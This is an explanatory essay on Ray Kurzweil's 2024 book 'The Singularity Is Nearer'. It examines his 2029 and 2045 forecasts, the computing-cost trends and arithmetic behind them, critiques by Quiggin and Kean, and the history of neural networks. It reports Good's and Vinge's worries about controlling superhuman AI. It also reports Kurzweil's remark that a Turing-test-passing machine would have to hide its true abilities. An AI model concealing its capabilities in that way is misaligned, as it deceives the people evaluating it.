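# Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Nearer: the forecast of human–AI merger by 2045 and its treatment of AI danger

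## The book, its author and its main claims

*The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* is a book of technological forecasting by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Viking published it in the United States on June 25, 2024. Kurzweil predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence by 2029, and that by about 2045 people will have joined their brains to AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times over. He calls the second event the Singularity. The book is a sequel to his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, which gave the same two dates. It also has chapters on consciousness, living standards, work, medicine and the dangers of new technology.

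### The author and his earlier books

Kurzweil has worked on AI since the early 1960s. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he was teaching himself to build computers in Queens, New York, at fourteen, and in high school he programmed one to compose piano music in the style of dead composers. He then studied under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, at MIT. His work on pattern recognition led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind. Later, after a challenge from Stevie Wonder, he built a synthesizer that imitates acoustic instruments. He now works in the industry he writes about, as a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary" at Google.

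Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In an essay on his website, part of the anniversary collection *celebrating* (2020), he explains that most inventors fail because they finish before the market and the supporting technologies are ready. He began modeling technology trends so that he could design projects for the computers that would exist several years later, and he then kept extending those trends further into the future.

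Three books lead up to this one. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) was an illustrated anthology with essays by leading AI researchers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the year by which a machine would pass for human in conversation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the forecast to 2045. Its sequel was due in 2021, then in 2022, and came out in 2024. Kurzweil was still finishing it in 2023, which is why it presents GPT-4 and the first Gemini models as the best AI available.

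### What Kurzweil means by the Singularity

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the expansion of intelligence and consciousness that will result when people merge with AI. He predicts that nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, will let people add layers of virtual neurons to their brains. These neurons will run in the cloud, on remote computers that the brain reaches over a network, and will give people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. In a radio interview just before publication, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he used more everyday terms, saying that people already think with their phones, but that phones are slow and it would be better if the thoughts just appeared.

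The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it is a point at which a function has no defined value (as in division by zero), and from physics, where it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. Kurzweil says he means it as a metaphor, since a quantity that grows exponentially is always finite. He takes from physics the idea of a limit to understanding, because he thinks people with today's brains cannot comprehend so radical a change. But he adds that people will enhance their own thinking quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens, and much of his optimism rests on this claim.

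Two earlier writers offered no such reassurance. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

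The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument but thought its proviso unlikely to hold. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway that would follow, "beyond any hope of control." He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also listed close links between computers and their users as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, and thought that building up from the human mind was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. Kurzweil's merger would therefore count as a Singularity in Vinge's sense too, though the two disagree over whether people would stay in charge of the process.

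Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the brain interfaces. Something like Good's machine would therefore arrive before the interfaces, and people would live alongside it for some years with the brains they have now.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools. He placed Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school, whose strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so its milestones can be dated. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. Good's school holds that such minds will improve themselves at a speed unrelated to the old curve. Yudkowsky argued that the mild versions of these ideas support each other but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes the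 trend will continue despite a change in who does the research.

Kurzweil's second date, 2045, seems vulnerable to this objection. He derived it from long-term trends, and it falls sixteen years after his date for human-level AI. He also expects AI to improve itself during the 2030s, and writes that taking humans out of AI development will "unlock stunning rates of progress." If he is right, it isn't obvious why the Singularity wouldn't arrive much sooner. One possible answer is that the merger depends on surgery, manufacturing and clinical testing, which faster thinking speeds up only in part.

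### Six epochs and two dates

Kurzweil places the merger in the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe, each growing out of the information processing of the one before. The first began with the laws of physics and the chemistry they allow. Life and DNA came in the second, and brains in the third. In the fourth, humans used their brains and thumbs to make technology that stores and handles information, from papyrus to hard drives. In the fifth, human thought merges with digital technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", which is arranged to compute as densely as physics permits.

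Kurzweil uses the scheme to show acceleration. By his figures, brains grew by about one cubic inch every 100,000 years, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys now doubles about every sixteen months. This is weak as a measurement because it compares a volume of tissue with a price. Three past epochs and a fourth still under way also don't make a fifth any more likely. They give the forecast a grand setting, but the evidence for it has to come from the technologies themselves.

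Kurzweil says humanity will enter the fifth epoch when a machine passes the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. He expects this by 2029 and treats it as the mark of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any cognitive task that an intelligent human can. He adds that a machine able to pass would already be far better than the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was not human.

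Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The publisher's jacket text dates it to the 2030s. In AI safety research, alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A badly aligned system is harder to correct the more its abilities exceed those of the people correcting it.

The second date, 2045, marks the end of a gradual process. Kurzweil writes that during the 2030s people will start to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud. The neocortex is the outer part of the mammalian brain, which he credits with abstract thought. He predicts that the nonbiological part of the mind will by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and many millions of times by 2045. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since going from a thousandfold to a millionfold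 takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each. In June 2024, Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was keeping both dates, though he thought the 2029 milestone would probably come early.

### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the case for the Singularity has five links.

1. **Computing gets exponentially cheaper.** Kurzweil attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. His main exhibit is a graph of the computing power a constant dollar has bought since 1939.
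2. **Cheap computing yields human-level AI.** Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, were a weak method for decades because computers were too slow and data too scarce. With enough of both, he argues, they are re-creating the powers of the neocortex.
3. **AI yields nanotechnology and advanced medicine.** Machines that do research faster than people will cure diseases, slow ageing and make it possible to engineer at very small scales.
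4. **Nanobots join brains to the cloud.** Robots no larger than blood cells will carry signals between neurons and remote computers. Nobody has built the kind he needs.
5. **People can manage the dangers.** Kurzweil concedes that failure would put human survival in question, but he sees promising ways to reduce each threat.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Computing could keep getting cheaper without giving machines some ability that people have. AI could reach and pass the human level without anyone finding a safe way to put billions of devices into a living brain. The nanobots might work but not arrive until 2080. The full forecast is therefore much less certain than any one of its parts. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance.

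The failures would also have different consequences. If the first or second link breaks, the world gets less powerful AI than Kurzweil expects. If the second holds and the fourth breaks, people share the world with superintelligent machines and never merge with them, the situation that worried Good and Vinge. The fifth link is last in the list but has to hold from the beginning, because an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI in 2032 would leave nobody able to merge with AI in 2045.

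### How the book divides its space

The contents page gives a rough idea of where Kurzweil put his effort.

| Part | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–6 | 6 |
| 1. Where Are We in the Six Stages? | 7–10 | 4 |
| 2. Reinventing Intelligence | 11–74 | 64 |
| 3. Who Am I? | 75–110 | 36 |
| 4. Life Is Getting Exponentially Better | 111–194 | 84 |
| 5. The Future of Jobs: Good or Bad? | 195–234 | 40 |
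| 6. The Next Thirty Years in Health and Well-Being | 235–266 | 32 |
| 7. Peril | 267–286 | 20 |
| 8. Dialogue with Cassandra | 287–292 | 6 |

The book has 292 pages of main text and runs to 419 pages with an appendix, 88 pages of notes and an index. The chapter "Peril" takes up 20 pages, or about 7 percent of the main text, and covers biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. The chapter on how life is improving is more than four times as long. Page counts measure attention, not quality, and some of Kurzweil's discussion of AI danger is in other chapters. In the first chapter, for example, he describes the merger and claims that AI will become an extension of people and not their competitor (p. 9).

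*The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil Review* (2024), posted by a reader on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, finds the book much less technical than its 2005 predecessor. According to the review, the earlier book used the vocabulary of computer engineering and had a couple of dozen graphs on the improvement of computers, while the new one has far fewer graphs, probably because the public now needs less persuading. Much of the space now goes to social progress. The New Republic's reviewer says two long chapters summarise the New Optimists, writers such as the psychologist Steven Pinker who hold that most long-run measures of human welfare are rising, and considers the chapters on social and economic disruption the weakest in the book.

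Kurzweil has also dropped the long chapter answering his critics. In 2005 he replied to theologians, Marxists, Malthusians and philosophers who doubt that machines can think, with ten pages for John Searle alone, whose "Chinese Room" argument holds that a computer can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. In the sequel he returns at length only to the problem of consciousness. This is an odd choice for an author who says the Singularity is now close, because a reader in 2024 would most want him to answer the objections that bear on the next twenty years, about whether the trend will last and whether anyone can control the machines.

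## The exponential trend in computing and what it can support

The law of accelerating returns describes a feedback loop between computers and the people who design them. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, points out that people drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while the engineers of 2005 used workstations that filled in many of the details. He also describes a second loop, in which companies invest more in improving computing as it gets cheaper and more useful.

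### The feedback loop as a formula

An appendix to the 2005 book reduces the first loop to two assumptions. The computing speed that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed. Together they imply that knowledge grows in proportion to itself: dW/dt = kW, where W is the stock of knowledge and k is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals however large it already is. For price-performance, meaning the computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, the formula is

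P(t) = P₀ · 2^(t/d)

where P₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time. After one doubling time a dollar buys twice as much computing. After ten it buys 1,024 times as much, and after thirty about a billion times.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ P(t) = log₂ P₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and an exponential climbs the same distance every year. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upward.

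The model depends heavily on its assumption of proportionality. Suppose that knowledge, W, grows at the rate dW/dt = kWᵃ. With a = 1, growth is exponential. With a = 2, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, a case Kurzweil considers and rejects because matter and energy are finite. With a = ½, which might describe a field where each discovery makes the next one harder to find, knowledge grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. That may be right, but it is a guess about how research works. The model explains why growth could be exponential, but the evidence that it has been comes from the price record.

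### The graph and its arithmetic

The main graph in the 2024 book plots the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he finished the book as it had in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months.

Kurzweil's 2024 book also compares computing with that of 1959. His summary for readers, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, says that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and half a trillion 85 years later.

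| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–2024 | 75 quadrillion-fold | 56 | 18 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion-fold | 40.5 | 19 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 13.5 | 16 months |

This exponential growth has been impressively steady through a world war and several changes of technology, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking as Kurzweil forecast. In 2005 he wrote that it had fallen from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by then, and he expected it to keep falling. If it had stayed at one year, a dollar in 2023 would have bought 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as much computing as in 2005. His later figure for this increase is 23 times lower. The 2005 appendix also forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2023. At half a trillion per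 dollar, $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴, a twentieth of that (adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap a little).

A shortfall of that size is easy to miss on the graph because the graph covers eighteen powers of ten. A machine ten times worse than the trend would sit one gridline too low, and the line would still look straight. At sixteen months per doubling, that machine would be more than four years behind the trend.

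The choice of machines also affects the curve. The caption describes the points as the "best achieved" price-performance of each period, so the graph leaves out ordinary office computers. This is reasonable for a forecast about what will become possible, but it smooths the curve, because a disappointing product drops out when a better one is on sale. It also lets the type of machine change over time, from general-purpose computers to chips specialised for AI, which do vast amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The meaning of "a computation" changes too. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so counting the 8-bit operations doubles the price-performance of the same chip. That gain is real for neural networks, which tolerate rough arithmetic, but much smaller for a physicist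 who needs precise numbers.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

The derivation of 2045 takes up about a page of the 2005 book, and it goes as follows.

1. **One brain.** Kurzweil takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to reproduce what a human brain does.
2. **All brains.** Ten billion people, a rounded-up 10¹⁰, give 10²⁶ calculations per second for humanity.
3. **The price of computing.** By the mid-2040s, he projects, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
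4. **Spending.** The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's purchases will therefore add 10³⁵ calculations per second.
5. **The ratio.** 10³⁵ divided by 10²⁶ is 10⁹, so the computing added in one year will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The figure for one brain is itself an extrapolation. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times per second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as that piece of retina, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. An extrapolation from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be safe, and allowed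 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the detailed behaviour of every neuron.

By the same calculation, the machines bought in a single year will match the computing power of all human brains by the early 2030s. Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity because, in his view, it is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence, whereas a billionfold expansion is. The projected trend reaches that level in 2045. Nothing in the calculation requires a threshold of a billion, and a different threshold would have given a different year.

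The projected curve is also very steep. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, or 10²⁰ with specialised chips and capacity borrowed over the internet. Getting from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ by 2045 would take twenty doublings in about fourteen years, or one about every eight months. Even the projection in the book's appendix, in which doubling keeps getting faster, doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049.

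Redoing the calculation with the trend that followed makes the date much later. Going from 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2024 to 10²⁶ takes 37.5 doublings, which would last until the early 2060s at one doubling a year, or the mid-2070s at one every sixteen months. Spending $100 trillion a year on computers, roughly the world's entire present output, would bring the date forward by only nine years.

Errors in the brain estimate now cause longer delays as well. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that they hardly mattered, because rapid growth in computing would soon make up for them. The table gives the delay in years for different doubling times. The last column uses an independent measurement discussed below.

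| If the brain needs more computing by a factor of | Kurzweil's 2005 estimate | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| 1 million | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 40 | 63 |

The 2024 book's forecast of a millionfold extension of each person's mind is easier to reach. A million times the brain's estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second is 10²². If prices keep halving every sixteen months, the hardware for one person would cost about $360,000 in 2045, or $3,600 if Moravec's figure for the brain is right. A rich country could conceivably afford that. The steady trend can therefore support something like the new book's claim about computing power, but not the calculation that produced the 2045 date.

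Kurzweil could answer that superhuman AI will design better chips and speed up the trend. Yudkowsky's objection then applies, and 85 years of data from before such AI existed can't be used to predict the new date.

### Whether the trend will last

Most exponential growth eventually stops. Rabbits released in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food, and technologies often follow a similar S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but argues that computing has been a series of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattened: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors,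 which by then had a niche in portable radios, replaced them.

Kurzweil adds that the laws of physics leave plenty of room for faster computers. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could in theory perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A more practical limit, for a device that doesn't run as hot as a nuclear explosion, is around 10⁴². Computing is therefore not about to hit an absolute physical limit, but that doesn't mean anyone will find a way to reach it or that each step will be cheap.

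The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, noted that transistors would have to be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years if the trend continued, and that the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold gain. Kurzweil puts the gain since 2005 at 11,200-fold, far more than that, so he was right that the exponential trend would outlast the industry's plans.

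Computing power kept growing, but not quite in the way Kurzweil described. He expected flat silicon chips to give way to three-dimensional molecular circuits, most likely made from carbon nanotubes. In the 2024 book, that change is still in the future. The speed of a single processor had already begun to level off in 2004, when Intel ran into problems with heat and switched to putting several processors on a chip. Much of the later growth came from running many calculations in parallel and building chips for one kind of work. These gains are large, but they all came within the fifth technology, integrated circuits, so the transition to a sixth remains untested. The four earlier transitions are encouraging but weak evidence that it will succeed, since computing attracts this kind of theory precisely because its growth didn't stop.

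Other measurements also show slower improvement than Kurzweil's. In an analysis from the era of the H100, a 2022 chip, the research institute Epoch AI found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. Doubling every 2.1 years gives a 380-fold improvement over eighteen years, compared with Kurzweil's 11,200-fold. The difference probably reflects what each side counts, including the precision of the arithmetic and the practice of picking the best machine. At the slower pace, the 2005 calculation would reach its threshold just after 2100. Hardware for a millionfold extension of one mind would cost about $20 million in 2045, or $200,000 on Moravec's estimate.

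An older estimate is slower still. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing work by the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi, reported that the data behind Moore's law fit a doubling time closer to three years than to the commonly cited eighteen months. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.) He said the difference matters a great deal for predictions as long-range as Kurzweil's.

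A computer's speed depends on fetching data as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only every 4.1 years, so fast processors increasingly wait for data. Users had already noticed this problem by 2005, when a commenter on one of Quiggin's posts, who had sold image-processing software to printers for thirteen years, wrote that real jobs doubled in speed about once a decade because disks and memory lagged behind processors.

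### Cheaper computing and the demand for it

The total amount of computing in the world depends on how much a dollar buys and how many dollars people spend, and the growth rates of the two add together. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and spending doubles every year, the total doubles about every eight months. Spending accounts for two-thirds of that growth rate, so someone who looked only at the total, or at the size of the largest computers, might mistake it for a dramatic acceleration in technology. Spending can rise very quickly from a low base, but it can't outgrow the economy, while the price of computing can in principle keep falling for a long time.

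According to Kling, Tuomi saw better computers as a response to demand and objected to treating them as if technology produced them on its own. This fits Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts research money, but it also means the loop can weaken if buyers lose interest in better computers.

In his blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge*, John Quiggin (2005) describes two ways that a thousandfold fall in the price of computing could go. Computers might do mostly what they do already, only faster and for almost nothing, in which case computing would shrink as a share of the economy and its contribution to growth would fade away. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each industry would start to improve as fast as computing does. His example is communications, where technical progress had run at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to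 around 70 percent from about 1990 for anything that could go digital.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Spending is price times quantity, so it varies with the price p as p^(1−ε). If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. Spending stays roughly constant, and the economy keeps growing at its usual 3 percent or so, only if the elasticity is very close to one. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because a small change in either direction leads to a very different future.

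Kurzweil's derivation of 2045 assumes that yearly spending on computing will reach $1 trillion by 2030 and stay there into the mid-2040s, while the price of computing falls at least a millionfold. This amounts to assuming a price elasticity of demand of one, for which he gives no argument. If demand responds more strongly to falling prices, his estimate of total computing power is too low. If it responds less strongly, his estimate is too high, because there won't be enough buyers for all the machines he counts.

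In 2005 John Quiggin thought the true value was a little above one, and he suggested a reason it might stay near there. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying computing power, so exponential growth in computing yields only linear progress in forecasts. If most valuable problems turn out like that, people will keep buying cheap computing, but it won't transform what they can do. If many don't, growth could speed up sharply. Quiggin was more sympathetic than most critics because he considered even a small chance of this worth planning for.

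Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprinted the review and observed that it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and economic growth. His subtitle puts superhuman AI twenty years away, but the demand argument doesn't depend on that timing. Very capable AI would give people many more uses for a computer, which would be a reason to expect high elasticity.

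### Crops, drugs and other physical things

Kurzweil's newer forecasts for food, manufacturing and medicine require computing to keep getting cheaper, but they also depend on a claim he made in 2005, that the term "information technology" would eventually cover the full range of economic activity.

The science writer Sam Kean disputes this step in *We Are the Borg*, his review of the 2024 book in The American Scholar. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he writes. A tomato plant takes a certain time to grow however quickly farmers exchange information, and somebody has to test a drug on living creatures even if it looks good on a computer. Kean expects similar bottlenecks in many fields to slow the approach to the Singularity. Quiggin met a similar delay when his copy of Kurzweil's 2005 book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's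 day, although he could download many other books in minutes.

Kurzweil's case is strongest in biology. Scientists had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2022, when DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of over 200 million. Moderna, with help from AI, found the sequence for its Covid vaccine in two days. Kurzweil adds in the 2024 book that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005. That means it has halved about fifteen times, falling even faster than the cost of computing. He concludes that researchers will soon be able to test billions of molecules in simulation and find cures for all diseases.

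These examples show that parts of biology already behave like an information technology, but they also show the limits of this. Moderna had its sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the months in between, even though everyone involved was hurrying to respond to a global emergency. If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived two days sooner. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law: when only part of a job speeds up, the slow part soon sets the total time.

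Kurzweil answers that simulation will take over clinical trials, the slow part, too. Simulation could certainly shorten them by ruling out bad candidates before anyone takes them. But to replace trials altogether, a simulation would have to predict a drug's effects throughout the human body over years, and the obvious way to check those predictions is to run trials. Confidence in simulation would therefore have to build at the pace of the trials themselves. A study of whether a treatment prevents dementia ten years later still takes ten years, at least until doctors have an early sign that they trust.

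Kean's objection is about how long things take, so it has less force against much of Kurzweil's argument, which is about what they cost. Automated indoor farms could make tomatoes much cheaper without making any plant ripen sooner, because a farmer can grow more of them at once. Lower costs may be enough for abundance, but the forecast of a merger by 2045 also depends on how long the work takes, and people will have to test the necessary devices in living brains.

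Kurzweil's own figures suggest a much slower pace outside computing. He says that the energy obtained from renewable sources doubles every four years, and he presents this as rapid change. At that rate it would grow 32-fold in twenty years, whereas a quantity that doubles every sixteen months would grow about 33,000-fold. Yet in the same piece he predicts that the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. For that to happen, the speed of progress in general would have to double about every nineteen months, which is roughly the historical pace of computing and well over twice as fast as his figure for renewable energy.

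## From cheap computing to human-level AI by 2029

A fast computer needs suitable software to do anything intelligent, so falling computing prices alone aren't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Kurzweil's case for 2029 therefore also depends on a claim about software, which he makes by comparing two ways of building AI that Marvin Minsky taught him in the 1960s. In the symbolic approach, programmers write an expert's reasoning as explicit rules. In the connectionist approach, they link many simple units into a neural network and adjust the links until the network gives the right answers.

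### Why rule-based AI stopped scaling

Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell developed the General Problem Solver, an early symbolic AI program, in 1959. It combined axioms one step at a time until they formed a proof. Kurzweil points out that with ten axioms to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. At one operation per combination, a 1959 computer running 100,000 operations per second would have needed about 32 million years to try them all. The Google cloud system he cites for 2023 would need four seconds. Cheap computing therefore helps symbolic AI search, but people still have to write its rules.

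MYCIN, a 1970s program, diagnosed infections using handwritten rules. Each rule combined several facts about a patient into a conclusion with a stated strength. In 1979, expert evaluators found that the program did at least as well as human doctors. But correcting a mistake in a system like this tended to cause new mistakes elsewhere. Kurzweil calls this limit the "complexity ceiling" and attributes it to the number of ways rules can combine. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, each of which could go wrong. That makes 31 combinations for five rules, 1,023 for ten, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Adding a rule to n existing ones creates 2ⁿ new combinations. If one combination in a trillion causes a fault, then beyond about forty rules each new rule adds more than one fault on average.

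The count exaggerates the problem. Kurzweil says that systems with many thousands of rules made reliable decisions in narrow fields, which would be impossible if any fixed share of all combinations of rules failed. Most rules never apply to the same case. His other objection, that people can't write down everything they know, is stronger. Since 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project has been trying to encode common sense, such as the fact that a dropped egg will break. There are millions of these facts, and hardly anyone has ever had a reason to state them.

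### Neural networks and the wait for cheap computing

A basic artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training shows the network examples and adjusts the weights after each one to move its output closer to the right answer. Kurzweil reports that a network can reach well over 90 percent accuracy even when only 60 percent of its training labels are correct, because scattered errors tend to cancel out.

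In 1964, while in high school, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell and tried out the Perceptron, a one-layer network that read printed letters. It could recognise a letter that he had partly covered, but it failed when he changed the font or size. Minsky and Seymour Papert later proved that such networks have strict limits. For example, they cannot compute "exclusive or", whose output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would need w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ to fire when either input alone is on. It would need θ ≥ 0 to stay off when both inputs are off, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ to stay off when both are on. The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ ≥ 0, so the last condition cannot hold. Kurzweil writes that the function requires feedback, but a second layer of neurons is enough.

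Rosenblatt had already told Kurzweil that more layers would solve the Perceptron's difficulties. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) ended most of the funding, and Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers needed more data and computing than anyone could afford until the mid-2010s. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

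The change surprised even specialists. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away, but the following month Google unveiled a system that could do it.

This history supports Kurzweil's claim that inadequate hardware held back neural networks, but they also needed the internet's supply of text and pictures, and better designs. The most important of these designs was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which underlies today's language models and which Kurzweil treats as a major breakthrough.

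Kurzweil didn't foresee this route. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, in 2005 he expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he preferred statistical methods he had used in speech recognition and had a low opinion of neural networks. Engineers then trained neural networks on text without first understanding how the brain works. Kurzweil's broader prediction that somebody would find a method once computing was cheap enough looks right, although his original reasons for expecting the software by 2029 look weak.

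### The neocortex as one repeated module

Kurzweil also uses the brain to explain why layers matter. He starts with the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the neocortex and stores scripts for practised movements such as signing one's name. When a person catches a ball, the cerebellum moves the hand so that hand and ball keep the same relative positions as in earlier catches, without solving equations of motion. This works well for familiar actions but doesn't produce new ideas.

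In an extract from *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2012) describes the neocortex's special ability as hierarchical thinking: people can arrange several things in a pattern, represent the pattern with a symbol, and use that symbol as one element of a larger pattern. In the Fortune interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said that the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, all running the same algorithm. When someone reads, low-level modules respond to the strokes of a letter, higher ones to letters, and those above them to words. Signals also travel downward, so a reader can make out a smudged letter from the rest of the word.

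If this is right, engineers need to reproduce only one mechanism and can then add copies at a pace that depends on the price of computing. But as Kurzweil acknowledged to Fortune, many neuroscientists assume that different brain regions run different algorithms. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that programmers had already built many systems on similar principles, often with poor results. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that pattern recognition explains perception but not emotion, imagination or will.

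Large language models have since weakened Marcus's objection. They too stack many copies of one design, and they have gained a wide range of abilities as they have grown. But their success doesn't confirm Kurzweil's theory of the brain, because a transformer isn't a copy of a cortical module.

Kurzweil has given several estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain. In *The Singularity*, an Edge talk from the early 2000s, he said that the brain's hundred trillion connections all work at once, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶). The 2024 book lowers the estimate to about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, because neurons usually fire far more slowly than they can. At his price of one dollar for half a trillion calculations per second, hardware to match one brain would cost about $40,000 on the old estimate and $200 on the new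 one.

Both figures describe a working adult brain, but a neural network must be trained before it is useful, and training a leading model takes vastly more computing than answering a question with it. The figures therefore help estimate how much computing human-level AI might need to run, but they are little help in predicting when someone will build it.

### What the 2029 forecast claims

Kurzweil has attached the 2029 date to several claims of very different strength. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. His definition of human-level AI is stricter, requiring a machine to do any cognitive task that an intelligent human can. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also made the stronger claim, more than once, that machines will "do everything that any human being can do" by that date. Taken literally, that would require one system to match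 the best mathematician, the best diagnostician and the best novelist, which no person has ever done. Beating all humans at every skill is harder still, and is close to the superintelligence that the jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer* dates to the 2030s.

A machine could meet the Turing-test forecast without meeting the others, since most people can't do original physics and a machine that imitates them doesn't have to either. The reverse is also possible, because a system that excels at mathematics might quickly fail at small talk. Kurzweil argues that any machine able to pass a valid test will have mastered language and common sense. He also claims that it would already outdo the best humans in most fields. That may be a good guess about the order in which AI gains its abilities, but passing a conversational test wouldn't show that it's true.

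### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

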